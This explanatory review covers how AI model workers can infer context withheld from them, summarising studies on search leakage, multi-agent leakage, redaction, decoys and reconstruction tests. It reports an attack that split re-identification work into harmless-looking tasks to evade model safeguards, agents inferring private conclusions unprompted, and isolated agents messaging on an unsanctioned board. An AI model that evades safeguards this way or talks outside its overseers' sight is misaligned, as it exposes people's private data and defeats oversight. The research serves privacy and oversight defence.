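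An earlier attack on Anthropic's interview transcripts provides some indirect evidence. According to Lermen and colleagues, the attacker split the work of identifying the scientists into tasks that each looked harmless, to get around the models' safeguards. The attack identified 6 people from 24 interviews. The models either failed to detect the purpose of their tasks or detected it and continued. Lermen and colleagues' own agent identified 9 scientists without splitting up the work, so hiding the purpose was not necessary to identify people.

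## What do harmless pieces reveal when a model combines them?

A model can identify a task from a sub-question that reveals almost nothing by itself if it has also seen the surrounding sub-questions. Intelligence analysts call this the mosaic effect, and officials classified whole telephone books because they feared it. Several recent experiments measure the effect in AI systems. In each, someone gets several pieces at once, whereas a designer who isolates a worker tries to give it only one.

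### A research agent's web searches

Companies use AI agents to answer questions that require both internal documents and the web. Each web search goes to an outside service, whose operator can read it. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that operator could learn from the searches alone.

In one example, an agent runs two web searches about the 2020 traffic growth of an invented company called Lee's Market, then finds the answer, 15 percent, in a private document. The next question depends on this figure, so the agent's third search combines "15%" with an unrelated public topic. An observer who reads all three searches can match the figure in the third to the topic of the first two and infer that Lee's online traffic grew by 15 percent.

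The benchmark has 1,001 chains of two to seven questions, and 790 of the chains mix private documents with public web pages. The answer to one question supplies a name or number that the agent needs for a later one. The agent completes a chain only if it gets every answer right.

The researchers chose questions that put private values at risk. For each question that led to a new document, a model wrote trial searches, and the researchers rejected the question if none of them contained the linking name or number. The observer also sees every search in order, with no other users' searches mixed in. The leakage rates therefore describe a hard case and don't estimate how often ordinary research agents leak.

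The observer is another language model, StepFun-3.5-Flash. It can't see the private documents, the agent's searches within them, its reasoning or its answers. It tries to do three things:

- guess the questions that the agent is researching (intent leakage)
- answer specific questions about the company's private documents (answer leakage)
- state private facts about the company without seeing any questions (full-information leakage)

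StepFun also judges, in separate calls, whether these guesses are right. The main measure, privacy leakage, counts a run as leaking if any of the observer's answers or claims at least partly matches a private fact. It doesn't include intent leakage.

The researchers first tested six models without any special training. Google's Gemma4-31B leaked private information least often, in 9.7 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B most often, in 42.9 percent. Gemma4-31B also completed the most chains, 63.6 percent, so an agent doesn't have to leak to do well.

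Some of the leakage that Gurung and colleagues measured is plain disclosure, and they don't report how many leaks required more than one search. In one of their examples of mosaic leakage, an agent nearly reveals the secret in a single search, for the year in which another invented company, MediConn, announced a 15 percent cut in consultation time.

### Training an agent to search discreetly

The team then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earn a reward. One version earned rewards only for steps that helped answer the questions, such as finding the right document. Another earned the same rewards but also received a penalty for searches that revealed private facts. The researchers tested both on 344 chains about a company that was not in the training data.

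| | Untrained | Trained for the task only | Trained with the privacy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains completed | 48.7% | 59.3% | 58.1% |
| Privacy leakage | 34.0% | 51.8% | 6.5% |
| Intent leakage | 51.1% | 63.5% | 24.2% |
| Answer leakage | 18.7% | 28.5% | 3.5% |
| Full-information leakage | 11.7% | 17.1% | 0.6% |
| Web searches per chain | 3.8 | 7.4 | 5.1 |

Training the agent only to do the task nearly doubled its web searches, which gave the observer more evidence to draw inferences from. Leakage rose along with performance, even though nobody rewarded the agent for leaking.

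To calculate the penalty, a separate classifier estimates the probability P that a list of searches leaks a private fact. The agent sends its searches in batches. For a new batch w, let W be the list of recent searches including w, and let W∖w be the same list without it. There are two costs:

direct cost = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W∖w), 0.5))

The penalty is the larger of the direct cost and the mosaic cost. Suppose P is 0.3 for the new batch alone, 0.4 for the earlier searches, and 0.9 for all of them together. The direct cost is 0 and the mosaic cost is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent is penalized for the combination even though neither part looked dangerous alone. If P had already been 0.8 for the earlier searches, the penalty would be only 0.1, because most of the leak had already happened.

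This resembles the way Yip's database system checked query histories for deductions, except that a learned estimate replaces the fixed rules. The estimate is often wrong. On test data, 62.5 percent of the classifier's alarms were correct, and it caught 76.3 percent of the lists that leaked. Even so, the penalty worked better when it accounted for earlier searches. An agent trained with only the direct part of the penalty leaked in 15.1 percent of runs, compared with 6.5 percent for one trained with the full penalty. Even the direct part covers some combinations, because one batch can contain several searches.

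The agent trained with the penalty learned mainly to leave identifying details out of its web searches. The company's name appeared in 16.8 percent of its searches, compared with 42.9 percent for the untrained agent, and percentages appeared in 5.3 percent, compared with 17.3 percent. In one chain, the untrained agent searched for MediConn's cloud migration by name and date. The trained agent searched for cloud migration trends in healthcare technology and still answered every question correctly.

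The team repeated the training with two other small models, and both leaked less when trained with the penalty than when trained for the task alone. They didn't always leak less than the original model, however. Gemma-3-4B originally leaked in only 0.7 percent of runs because it rarely searched the web. After training with the penalty, it completed more than twice as many chains but leaked in 3.7 percent of runs.

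### How much of the task the searches reveal

Intent leakage is the measure closest to reconstruction by a model worker, because the observer has to work out what someone else is researching. This is easier than naming a parent task, because the observer may make twice as many guesses as there are questions in the chain and succeeds if one guess substantially matches one question. A web search often comes close to stating the question behind it, so success may require little inference.

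The privacy penalty cut intent leakage by more than half, even though the classifier had learned only from leaked answers and facts. Leaving out names and figures evidently hid some of the questions too. But the agent still revealed at least one question in about a quarter of runs.

A different observer found much more. Gurung and colleagues took the searches from 100 of the test chains and had both StepFun and Claude Opus 4.7 examine them:

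| Agent | Privacy leakage, StepFun | Privacy leakage, Opus 4.7 | Intent leakage, StepFun | Intent leakage, Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.3% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 96.3% |
| Trained for the task only | 49.7% | 75.7% | 71.0% | 99.0% |
| Trained with the privacy penalty | 7.3% | 14.3% | 19.0% | 75.7% |

The penalty greatly reduced privacy leakage by both StepFun's count and Opus's. Opus's count matters because StepFun had also written the list of private facts and labelled the classifier's training data, so the agent might have learned only to hide facts from StepFun. The results for intent are less reassuring. By StepFun's count, the agent trained with the penalty hid its questions in about four out of five runs, but by Opus's count, it revealed at least one question in three out of four runs.

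Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because Opus replaced StepFun as both guesser and judge. Opus might be better at guessing the questions, or it might accept looser matches. The judge has less discretion when scoring answer leakage, since each guess must match a specific value. On that measure, leakage for the untrained agent was slightly lower with Opus (18.0 percent) than with StepFun (19.0 percent). Giving both models' guesses to the same judge would separate the two effects. Until someone does this, a designer shouldn't assume that searches that hide a task from a weak model also hide it from a strong one.

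In a divided task, the lead agent is like the research agent. It knows the whole task, and its sub-questions resemble the web searches. The observer is like a worker that has collected every sub-question in order. A worker with only one sub-question would have much less information, so these rates don't apply to it directly. But a worker's instructions are usually longer than a search phrase and may come with a document, so one sub-question could reveal more than a single search does.

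### Warnings and redaction

The same study tested two defences that don't require training. One was a note in the agent's instructions warning that people outside the company might see its web searches. Privacy leakage fell from 9.7 to 1.9 percent for Gemma4-31B and from 34.0 to 25.5 percent for Qwen3-4B, but the note made no difference when StepFun was the research agent. Qwen3-4B seems to have leaked less mainly because it searched the web less, and the share of chains it completed fell from 48.7 to 44.5 percent. The note did little to hide the agent's questions from Opus, which still found intent leakage in 95.0 percent of runs.

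The other defence was a program that removed names, dates and figures from each search before sending it. A mild version removed only those the agent had already seen in private documents. For the untrained Qwen3-4B, this cut privacy leakage from 34.0 to 11.6 percent without reducing the number of chains completed. A strict version removed every name, date and figure the program recognised. Leakage fell to 3.8 percent, but the agent completed only 42.5 percent of chains.

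Strict redaction worked best on the agent trained with the privacy penalty. Privacy leakage fell to 1.1 percent and intent leakage to 4.7 percent. The agent still completed 52.6 percent of chains, more than the untrained agent did without redaction. StepFun was the observer in these tests, so a stronger model might recover more from the redacted searches.

### Facts split across agents

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, studied a company whose facts are divided among several agents. Each agent guards one table, which might match customer numbers to names, purchases or insurance claims. An adversary, also a model, questions the agents in turn and joins their answers. In one example, it learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and infers that he is checking himself for one.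 Hinke looked for this kind of second path in databases, but here a different agent guards each step.

The researchers gave the adversary a correct plan for collecting the facts, so the results don't show whether it could have found one by itself. Their 119 scenarios included both sensitive and harmless conclusions, so a defence couldn't score well by refusing everything. Qwen3-32B played the adversary throughout, while the guards used Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.

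Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of sensitive cases in which the adversary failed, then the percentage of harmless cases in which it succeeded. Higher is better for both.

| What the guards use | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own table and step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| The above, plus a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
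| The above, plus past queries | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| The above, plus an estimate of what the adversary knows | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| List and past queries, with several votes by one guard | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| List and shared histories, with a vote by every guard | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

When the Qwen and Gemini guards could see only their own tables, they protected sensitive conclusions no more than harmless ones. Against the Qwen guards, for example, the adversary succeeded in 68.9 percent of sensitive cases and the same share of harmless ones. Its failures in the other 31.1 percent of sensitive cases are therefore not evidence that the guards were cautious.

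GPT-5 did distinguish sensitive cases from harmless ones. The adversary failed in 70.5 percent of sensitive cases and 36.4 percent of harmless ones, although each guard had only its own table and the current query. This is the closest result here to a worker recognising the purpose of a single piece. However, GPT-5 may have reacted to sensitive-looking data, such as health claims, without inferring the adversary's goal.

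A history of past queries helped GPT-5 considerably but did not help Qwen3-32B. A guard with a history still has to work out what the earlier answers reveal together, just as a database needs rules for interpreting its log. Asking the guards to estimate what the adversary knew made all three models much more protective, but it also made them obstruct more harmless requests.

In the last defence, the guards share their histories of questions and answers, though not their tables, and any guard can veto an answer. With Qwen and Gemini, this gave good protection while allowing more harmless requests than the other strong defences. It would be a poor choice for a designer who wants to keep workers ignorant, because to recognise a dangerous combination, each guard has to see what the others have released, which is some of the context that isolation is meant to hide.

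### Facts split across tools

An agent can also combine the pieces by itself while doing an ordinary job. In an example from *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete agreements are valid. It concludes that the user may be looking for another job and says so in the report for the user's manager.

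The 2026 revision of the paper presents TOP-Bench, a benchmark of 1,000 invented cases. In each case, the agent can choose from six tools and needs the records from two to five of them to complete its task. Each necessary record also contains a fragment of a private conclusion. No single record supports that conclusion with high confidence, even together with the user's request, but the combined fragments do. The user doesn't ask for the conclusion, and the agent can complete the task without stating it.

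Six models completed 98.0 percent of the tasks on average, but stated or clearly implied the private conclusion in 88.6 percent of cases. GPT-5.4 leaked the least, at 86.4 percent. In one background check, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B received the same two records. Both correctly reported that the records matched, but Qwen3-32B added that a code in them referred to custody and a court outcome.

Leakage rose from 78.7 percent when the conclusion depended on two records to 93.4 percent when it depended on five. The extra records may have added evidence, since the agent needed all of them for its task and the researchers had written each one to support the conclusion. Records in real files seldom fit together so neatly, and the researchers didn't estimate how often such leaks occur in practice.

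Nobody asked the models for the private conclusions, so these results are also evidence of what models infer unprompted. When the evidence fits together and is all in one context, current models often draw the conclusion and write it down. A model may have drawn the conclusion even if its answer omits it. Four of the models were run with reasoning turned on, and in 440 of those 4,000 runs the conclusion appeared in the written reasoning but not in the answer.

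Instructions to protect privacy had a limited effect. With reasoning off, the best of three prompts lowered those four models' average leakage from 89.4 to 86.7 percent. With reasoning on, the best prompt lowered it from 81.4 to 69.8 percent, but the share of completed tasks also fell, from 97.9 to 94.2 percent. Qiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on examples of safe and unsafe answers. On a separate set of 500 cases, its leakage fell from 78.4 to 64.8 percent, with little loss of task completion.

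These measures concern what the agent writes in its answer. They would help a user who doesn't want the manager to read about a job search. A designer who wants to keep a worker ignorant needs to prevent the inference itself, because an agent that has learned not to mention a conclusion may still act on it.

Isolation would prevent most of these inferences, because the researchers made sure that one record was never enough. A worker that received only the restaurant charge could process the expense without being able to infer the job search. A more suggestive record, such as the search about non-compete agreements, might still hint at it. Giving a worker even two records can remove most of the protection, as the 78.7 percent figure shows.

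### From a name to a profile

An agent that can search the web can find the other pieces itself. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the names and employers of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent collected about 96 facts per person in 21 minutes, and 93 percent of them were correct. Human experts took 18 minutes and found about 15, all correct. Models without web search produced very few facts, nearly all of them wrong, so the agent's success came from searching rather than from what the model remembered.

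Many of the 96 facts were probably stated outright on a web page, so the total doesn't show how much the agent inferred by combining sources. Researchers also have unusually detailed public records. Unlike a worker trying to identify its client, the agent started with a name. But if a worker with a search tool infers a name from its sub-question, it can collect the rest the same way.

### Pieces that come together in training

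Fresh contexts keep the pieces of a task apart only while the system is running, because the company can later train a new model on its workers' logs. Suppose one log records that Lind leads project P12 and another records that Lind visits client C4. No worker had both facts in its context, but the new model is trained on both. When a later sub-question mentions P12, the model might connect it with C4, even though nothing in its context links the two.

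Treutlein and others (2024) studied this kind of inference, in which hints about a fact are scattered across many training documents. Removing every document that states the fact would leave the hints in place. In the example, the company could delete every log that names P12's sponsor and still train the new model on everything needed to identify the sponsor.

A worker based on this model would still receive only one piece of its current task, but its outside knowledge would now include the company's earlier work. An inspector who read only the sub-question would not see that knowledge. The company could test for it by asking the model, before and after training, about facts that no single log states, and comparing the answers.

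### Workers that pool their pieces

Workers can also combine their pieces while the system is running, if they have a way to exchange them. In the earlier example with 1,024 possible tasks, three workers that shared their sub-questions could usually identify the task.

A designer can't assume that workers will stay separate just because nobody gave them permission to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board. A worker that can read the others' sub-questions is in the same position as the observer who read all of a research agent's searches.

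## How can context be kept from a model worker, and what does that cost?

A worker infers the context hidden from it using what it learned in training and what the designer gives it. The designer usually can't change the training, so has to change the input. Researchers built most of the tools for doing this to protect people who send personal details to a company's model. These tools hide names and illnesses better than they hide a request's purpose.

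### Masking and rewriting

The simplest measure is masking, in which a program blanks out names, places, dates and similar details. Masking leaves clues such as local slang, from which GPT-4 could still infer where Reddit users lived.

*Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) instead uses one model to guess the writer's age, location and other attributes from the text and explain each guess. A second model rewrites the passages that revealed those attributes, and the first tries again on the new version. In a test on 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 inferred 86.7 percent of the attributes from the original comments and 66.3 percent after a commercial tool had masked them. After three rounds of guessing and rewriting, with GPT-4 in both roles, it inferred 45.3 percent. Without the explanations, GPT-4 hid less in five rounds of rewriting than it hid in two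 rounds with them.

Rewriting removes specific facts more thoroughly than general ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could still name the writer's country 46.1 percent of the time, but the city only 1.3 percent of the time. This is good enough for someone who wants to stay anonymous, but less useful for hiding a task's purpose, because the fact that could change a worker's behaviour may be a general one, such as that the client makes weapons.

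*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tests the redaction of organisations' secrets as well as people's. It uses 514 texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State. Written policies define what is secret, such as the terms of a negotiation. The paper lists 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from the original texts, and a judge model checked which of them a reader could still infer after redaction.

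| Method | Secret facts hidden | Harmless facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking by GPT-5 | 38.9% | 80.2% |
| One rewrite by GPT-5 | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| Two rewrites by GPT-5 | 77.1% | 45.6% |
| Two rewrites by GPT-5-mini | 80.9% | 37.6% |

The combination in the last row hid more of the secret facts than any other in the main comparison of 11 models, but it still left about a fifth of them inferable and lost more than 60 percent of the harmless facts. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, so a stronger judge might infer more.

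Jeon and colleagues also had a model redact texts one short passage at a time, without access to later passages. The share of secret facts it hid fell from 64.1 to 55.2 percent, because some passages reveal a secret only when combined with later ones. The same problem arises when a designer redacts each sub-question before writing the next, and it arose in databases that had to answer each query before the user's later queries arrived.

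A tool can hide most secret details and still miss at least one in many records. If it hides each detail 93 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it hides every detail in only about 70 percent of records that contain five. In *Privasis* (2026), frontier models handled more than 90 percent of the details correctly, but fully succeeded on only 64 to 70 percent of ordinary records and 10 to 13 percent of hard ones. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) concludes that people often overestimate these methods, because a model can reconstruct missing details from the meaning of what remains.

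### What a gap reveals

Masking can reveal information to a worker, as a refusal did to a database user. If Acme's program masks a client's name only when the client is secret, a worker that reads a masked name learns that the client is secret. To avoid this, the program has to mask every client's name, just as a safe database has to decide whether to refuse a query without looking at the true answer. As with the database, this also withholds harmless information, because workers lose names they could safely have seen.

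The size of a gap can reveal more. *Story Beyond the Eye* (2022) found that a typical PDF made in Microsoft Word leaks about 13 bits of information about a redacted surname, through tiny shifts in the positions of the remaining characters. That is enough to identify one surname among 8,192 equally likely ones. A worker that receives plain text doesn't get these positions, but a row of asterisks as long as the missing name would reveal its length. A fixed-length marker avoids this, though one that reads "hospital" still discloses the type of client.

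Another option is to leave no visible gap. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), one model fills the masked spaces with general wording. Its instructions forbid it to restore details that someone could look up online, such as a distinctive sequence of research methods. Unlike a cover story, a general phrase can be true, and when it is, other records won't contradict it. But "a client in the shipping industry" may still identify Eastmere Port Authority if Acme has no other client in shipping.

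### A trusted model that rewrites the request

In *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024), a small model on the user's own computer decides what a stronger model elsewhere may read. It reads the whole request and writes a new one without the private details. The stronger model answers the new request, and the small model uses that answer and the original request to write the final reply.

The researchers tested this on 237 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, with GPT-4o-mini as the stronger model and Llama-3.1-8B as the small one. Quality in the table is the percentage of requests for which a judge model rated the reply at least as good as the original.

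| What the stronger model receives | Quality | Private items revealed |
|---|---|---|
| The original request | 88.2% | 100% |
| The request with private items masked | 77.2% | 0% |
| A request rewritten by the small model | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Nothing, because the small model replies alone | 81.5% | 0% |

Masking did worse than using the small model alone. Rewriting recovered most of the lost quality, but it gained only four points over the small model alone. Human raters agreed with the judge's verdicts only 65 to 71 percent of the time, so the four-point gain is uncertain. Rewriting raised fees for the stronger model by about a fifth, from 6.3 to 7.6 cents for the whole test, not counting the cost of running the small model.

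The rewritten requests usually keep their purpose. One user wanted an email applying for a job at Wipro in Noida, India. The small model asked for a formal email expressing interest in a job as a processor in an operations department. This hides the employer and the city, but the request is still clearly for a job application. In another case, the small model hid too much and asked about cheap transport when the user wanted an email rewritten.

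The 7.5 percent figure counts only explicit items such as names and companies. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counts every clause that reveals something personal. The paper's own rewriting system left 40.5 percent of these clauses in the request, even in its strictest mode, and PAPILLON leaked only slightly less on the same test.

This design also needs someone who knows everything. With databases, a reviewer has a similar role, reading a secret document and preparing a version for outsiders. In a divided task, the lead agent would do this. The design makes sense if the designer trusts a small local model more than a powerful one. It doesn't help a designer who worries that *any* model that understands the task might misbehave, because the rewriter has to understand it.

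### Splitting a request and adding decoys

*ConfusionPrompt* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2024) hides real questions among false ones. A program on the user's computer splits the request into sub-questions and writes decoys for each, with the same structure but different details, such as "school teachers" in place of "software engineers". It sends both the real questions and the decoys to the model, then combines only the answers to the real ones into a reply.

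Splitting a request into sub-questions makes it affordable to hide private details among false ones. Suppose a request has m private details, and each must be hidden among k possible values, including the true one. An observer who already knows some of the details could discard every version that doesn't match them, so protecting the rest in an unsplit request requires every combination, or kᵐ versions. If each sub-question has only one private detail, the system needs k versions of each, or m × k in total. With three details and k = 10, that is 30 questions instead of 1,000. In tests, splitting cut the fees by a factor of 3.3 on average at k = 10 and 18.2 at k = 50. The user still pays for at least k questions to get one useful answer.

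A decoy has to be about as believable as the real question. If π(q) is how likely the observer thought question q was before seeing the group, the probability that q is real becomes

π(q) / (sum of π over all the questions in the group).

With one real question and nine equally likely decoys, this gives a probability of 10 percent. If each decoy is a tenth as likely as the real question, the probability rises to 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53 percent. Mai and colleagues found that two classifiers did little better than chance at picking out the real question when every decoy was perfectly fluent. But those classifiers were small models, and a fluent decoy such as "Which underwater microphones suit a bakery?" can still be too implausible to pass for a real order.

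Cover stories had the same requirement, but it was harder to meet, because a cover story has to agree with everything the reader knows about one particular flight, while a decoy only has to look like something that someone might ask. Decoys can also fail when a user repeats a question. If Acme asks about client C4 every week with new decoys each time, C4 is the only name that appears every week. Acme has to reuse the same decoys, just as a statistical database should add the same noise when someone repeats a query.

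These results assume an observer who reads the whole group. An isolated worker gets one question and can't compare it with the others. If it doesn't know that decoys exist, they won't change what it infers from a real question. If it does know, it may doubt whether its answer matters, but it can still see what kind of question it was given. Mai and colleagues describe their method as better than no protection, not as a substitute for a formal guarantee.

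### Noise with a formal guarantee

Differential privacy can also apply to text. One method replaces each word with a randomly chosen word that tends to have a similar meaning. Another has a model paraphrase the request, with controlled randomness in its choice of words. Mai and colleagues compared both methods with decoys. GPT-4o answered the questions, and each hidden detail had about 15 alternatives. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

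| What the model receives | Yes-or-no questions | Questions with several steps | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original question | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Sub-questions with decoys | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Noisy words, ε = 10 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| A noisy paraphrase, ε = 10 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.58 |

Random guessing scores 0.50 on the yes-or-no questions, so the noise removed everything the model needed to answer them. The researchers were comparing these methods with their own system, and less noise would have done less damage, but ε = 10 is already a weak privacy guarantee.

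A worker, like a ground crew, usually needs exact details, and a question about the wrong engineer is useless to it. Noise works better when the worker needs typical data rather than particular facts. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes methods that generate artificial documents under differential privacy, which an agent can consult freely. A worker could use invented salaries to write a program that sorts Acme's payroll, though the task would still reveal that the data was for a payroll.

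### Why encryption hides text from the operator but not the model

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read. A user encrypts 3 and 5 and sends them to a server. The server combines the two encrypted values and returns a third, which the user decrypts to get 8. A language model is a very long series of such calculations, so in principle a server can run the model on an encrypted request and return an encrypted answer without the server's operator learning either.

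When a model computes on encrypted text, its calculations still depend on what the text means, or the decrypted answer would be useless. If the model would refuse an unencrypted request because it looks like part of a fraud, an exact encrypted version of the same calculation produces the same refusal, which the user reads after decryption. Encryption therefore hides the request from the people who run the model but doesn't stop the model from drawing inferences from it.

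Secure hardware, which keeps data in a protected part of a processor, has the same limit. Lahjouji and Colaco class both as defences against an untrusted infrastructure, not against the agent's own behaviour. Using either to keep context from a worker would repeat the mistake of expecting an A1 database to prevent inference. According to Mai and colleagues, encrypted inference on large models also takes a great deal of computation and requires the company running the model to rebuild its systems.

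### Fresh contexts and controlled messages

A worker that starts with a fresh context still receives its current sub-question, any attached documents and the standing instructions. The main drawback is that the designer has to restate anything the worker needs from an earlier step, and each restatement can reveal context that was meant to be withheld.

Stored memory can undo a worker's isolation. According to Lahjouji and Colaco, information that an agent saves during one task can resurface in another, even for a different user, and none of the controls they surveyed fully solves the problem of deleting it. They recommend information-flow control, which labels each piece of data and keeps the label attached when agents copy the data or combine it with other data. A fixed program outside the model blocks any message whose label the recipient is not allowed to receive. This is close to the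 "no write-down" rule of multilevel databases.

Such a system could keep Lind's project and Lind's travel log out of the same context. Someone would first have to notice that the two together reveal something sensitive and write a rule to separate them, as database designers did for their lists of sensitive sets. The labels also don't limit what a worker can infer from a single permitted document.

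### A reconstruction test

A designer can test how much a worker can infer. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) used such a test on texts about companies. After masking a text, the researchers asked a model to identify the company, its industry and the date, and to guess if it was unsure. They accepted the masked text only if the model identified neither the company nor the date.

For a divided task, the test could work like this:

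1. List the hidden context, such as the client, the industry and the purpose.
2. Collect sub-questions from past tasks where the answers are known.
3. Give a strong model exactly what the worker receives, including instructions, file names and descriptions of tools.
4. Ask for its best guess about each hidden item and how confident it is.
5. Compare its score with that of someone who always guesses the most common answer.

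Suppose Acme tests 200 sub-questions, and 80 of them come from defence projects, the most common kind. Someone who always guesses "defence" is right 40 percent of the time. The model names the correct industry for 124 sub-questions, or 62 percent. With 200 cases, chance typically moves a score by about 3.5 points, so the model's 22-point lead is clear evidence of reconstruction.

Acme then rewrites the sub-questions and repeats the test. The model gets 88 right, or 44 percent. The four-point lead could easily be luck, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 37 to 51 percent, so the test can't rule out a real lead of ten points either.

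A few serious leaks may not show up in the average. Suppose the model was at least 90 percent confident about 20 of the rewritten sub-questions and got 19 of them right, while the usual guess of "defence" would have been right for only 8. On the other 180, it got 69 right, compared with 72 for the usual guess. The rewriting would then have worked on those 180 but failed almost completely on the first 20, which Acme should look at individually.

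A worker can act differently if it only suspects that a sub-question belongs to a task it would refuse, so the designer should also ask the model how likely that is and compare the answer with the base rate.

### What a pass does not show

A test of whether a model can infer withheld context gives a result only for that model. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that text which defeats one attacker may not defeat a more capable one, or one with extra background knowledge. In MosaicLeaks, a stronger observer could infer far more of the search agents' questions than a weaker one could.

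The tester should also be a different model from the one that guided the rewriting. If GPT-4 points out clues for another copy to remove and then grades the result, it may miss the same clues both times. Staab and colleagues therefore checked their main results with other models as the final attacker.

A better prompt or more time to reason can turn a pass into a failure, and a model may decline to guess when it could have guessed correctly. The designer can reduce these risks by trying several prompts and counting refusals separately from wrong answers. Testing one sub-question at a time is also weak evidence about a worker that keeps its memory, or about several workers that exchange messages. In those cases, the tester needs to run the whole series of sub-questions in order.

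Even then, a failed attempt at reconstruction doesn't prove that reconstruction is impossible, just as a search by AERIE that found nothing didn't prove that a database was safe. A successful reconstruction is more informative, because it identifies a specific input that leaks. It may still overstate the practical risk, since a worker answering its sub-question might never infer who wanted the answer.

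### What the work loses

People who build agent systems have reasons to give workers more context. In 2025 Anthropic explained why its subagents need detailed instructions, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued that agents should share context. A worker at Acme told only to "summarise this report on microphones" doesn't know whether the reader cares about price, range or reliability. If another worker assumes something different, the two summaries won't fit together.

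These arguments came from experience, whereas Liu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, though on ordinary requests to a model rather than divided tasks. They took 384 requests, each containing five personal statements, removed one statement at a time, and had a separate model score the answers before and after. The scores have no natural unit, but their signs and relative sizes are informative.

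The effect depended on the task and the kind of detail removed. When users wanted the model to carry out a specific task, removing facts about their relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points, while removing facts about their health raised it by 0.19. Removing financial details from requests for information raised the score by 0.56. The 1,920 statements cover 42 combinations of task and detail, so some of these averages probably rest on few cases, and the small gains may be noise. The large loss is easier to believe, since a model can't plan a family event well without knowing who is in the family.

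False details can do more harm than missing ones. For health facts in specific tasks, replacing the true detail with an invented one scored 14.04 points worse than deleting it, because the model based its answer on the false detail. Database users with low clearance had the same problem when they acted on a cover story. In personal conversations, where tone matters more than accuracy, inventing a health detail scored slightly better than deleting it.

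Some details can also substitute for each other. Removing both a person's social role and their habits caused a smaller loss than the two separate losses would suggest. The word "student" already implies studying, so deleting only the mention of studying hides little and causes little loss. This is a new form of the database researchers' second path, and a designer who removes one detail at a time will tend to underestimate both the leak and the loss from closing it.

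Still, many sub-tasks probably need very little context. A worker can convert units, sort a list, check one step of a proof or look up a boiling point without knowing who asked. In ConfusionPrompt, splitting the questions sent to GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about the same scores as sending the originals on two of three tests. In MosaicLeaks, the search agent that learned to leave private details out of its queries completed almost as many chains as one trained only for the task.

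Sometimes the designer can put the missing detail back after the worker finishes. In one version of Liu and colleagues' system, a local model adds the user's private details to the finished answer. Without this step, the share of answers that were at least as good as the originals fell from 65.5 to 62.0 percent, while the amount of private information sent out stayed the same. Adding details later works when the worker doesn't need them to do its task, such as drafting a letter with a blank for the client's name, but a worker can't decide whether Acme should accept a contract without knowing what the contract is for.
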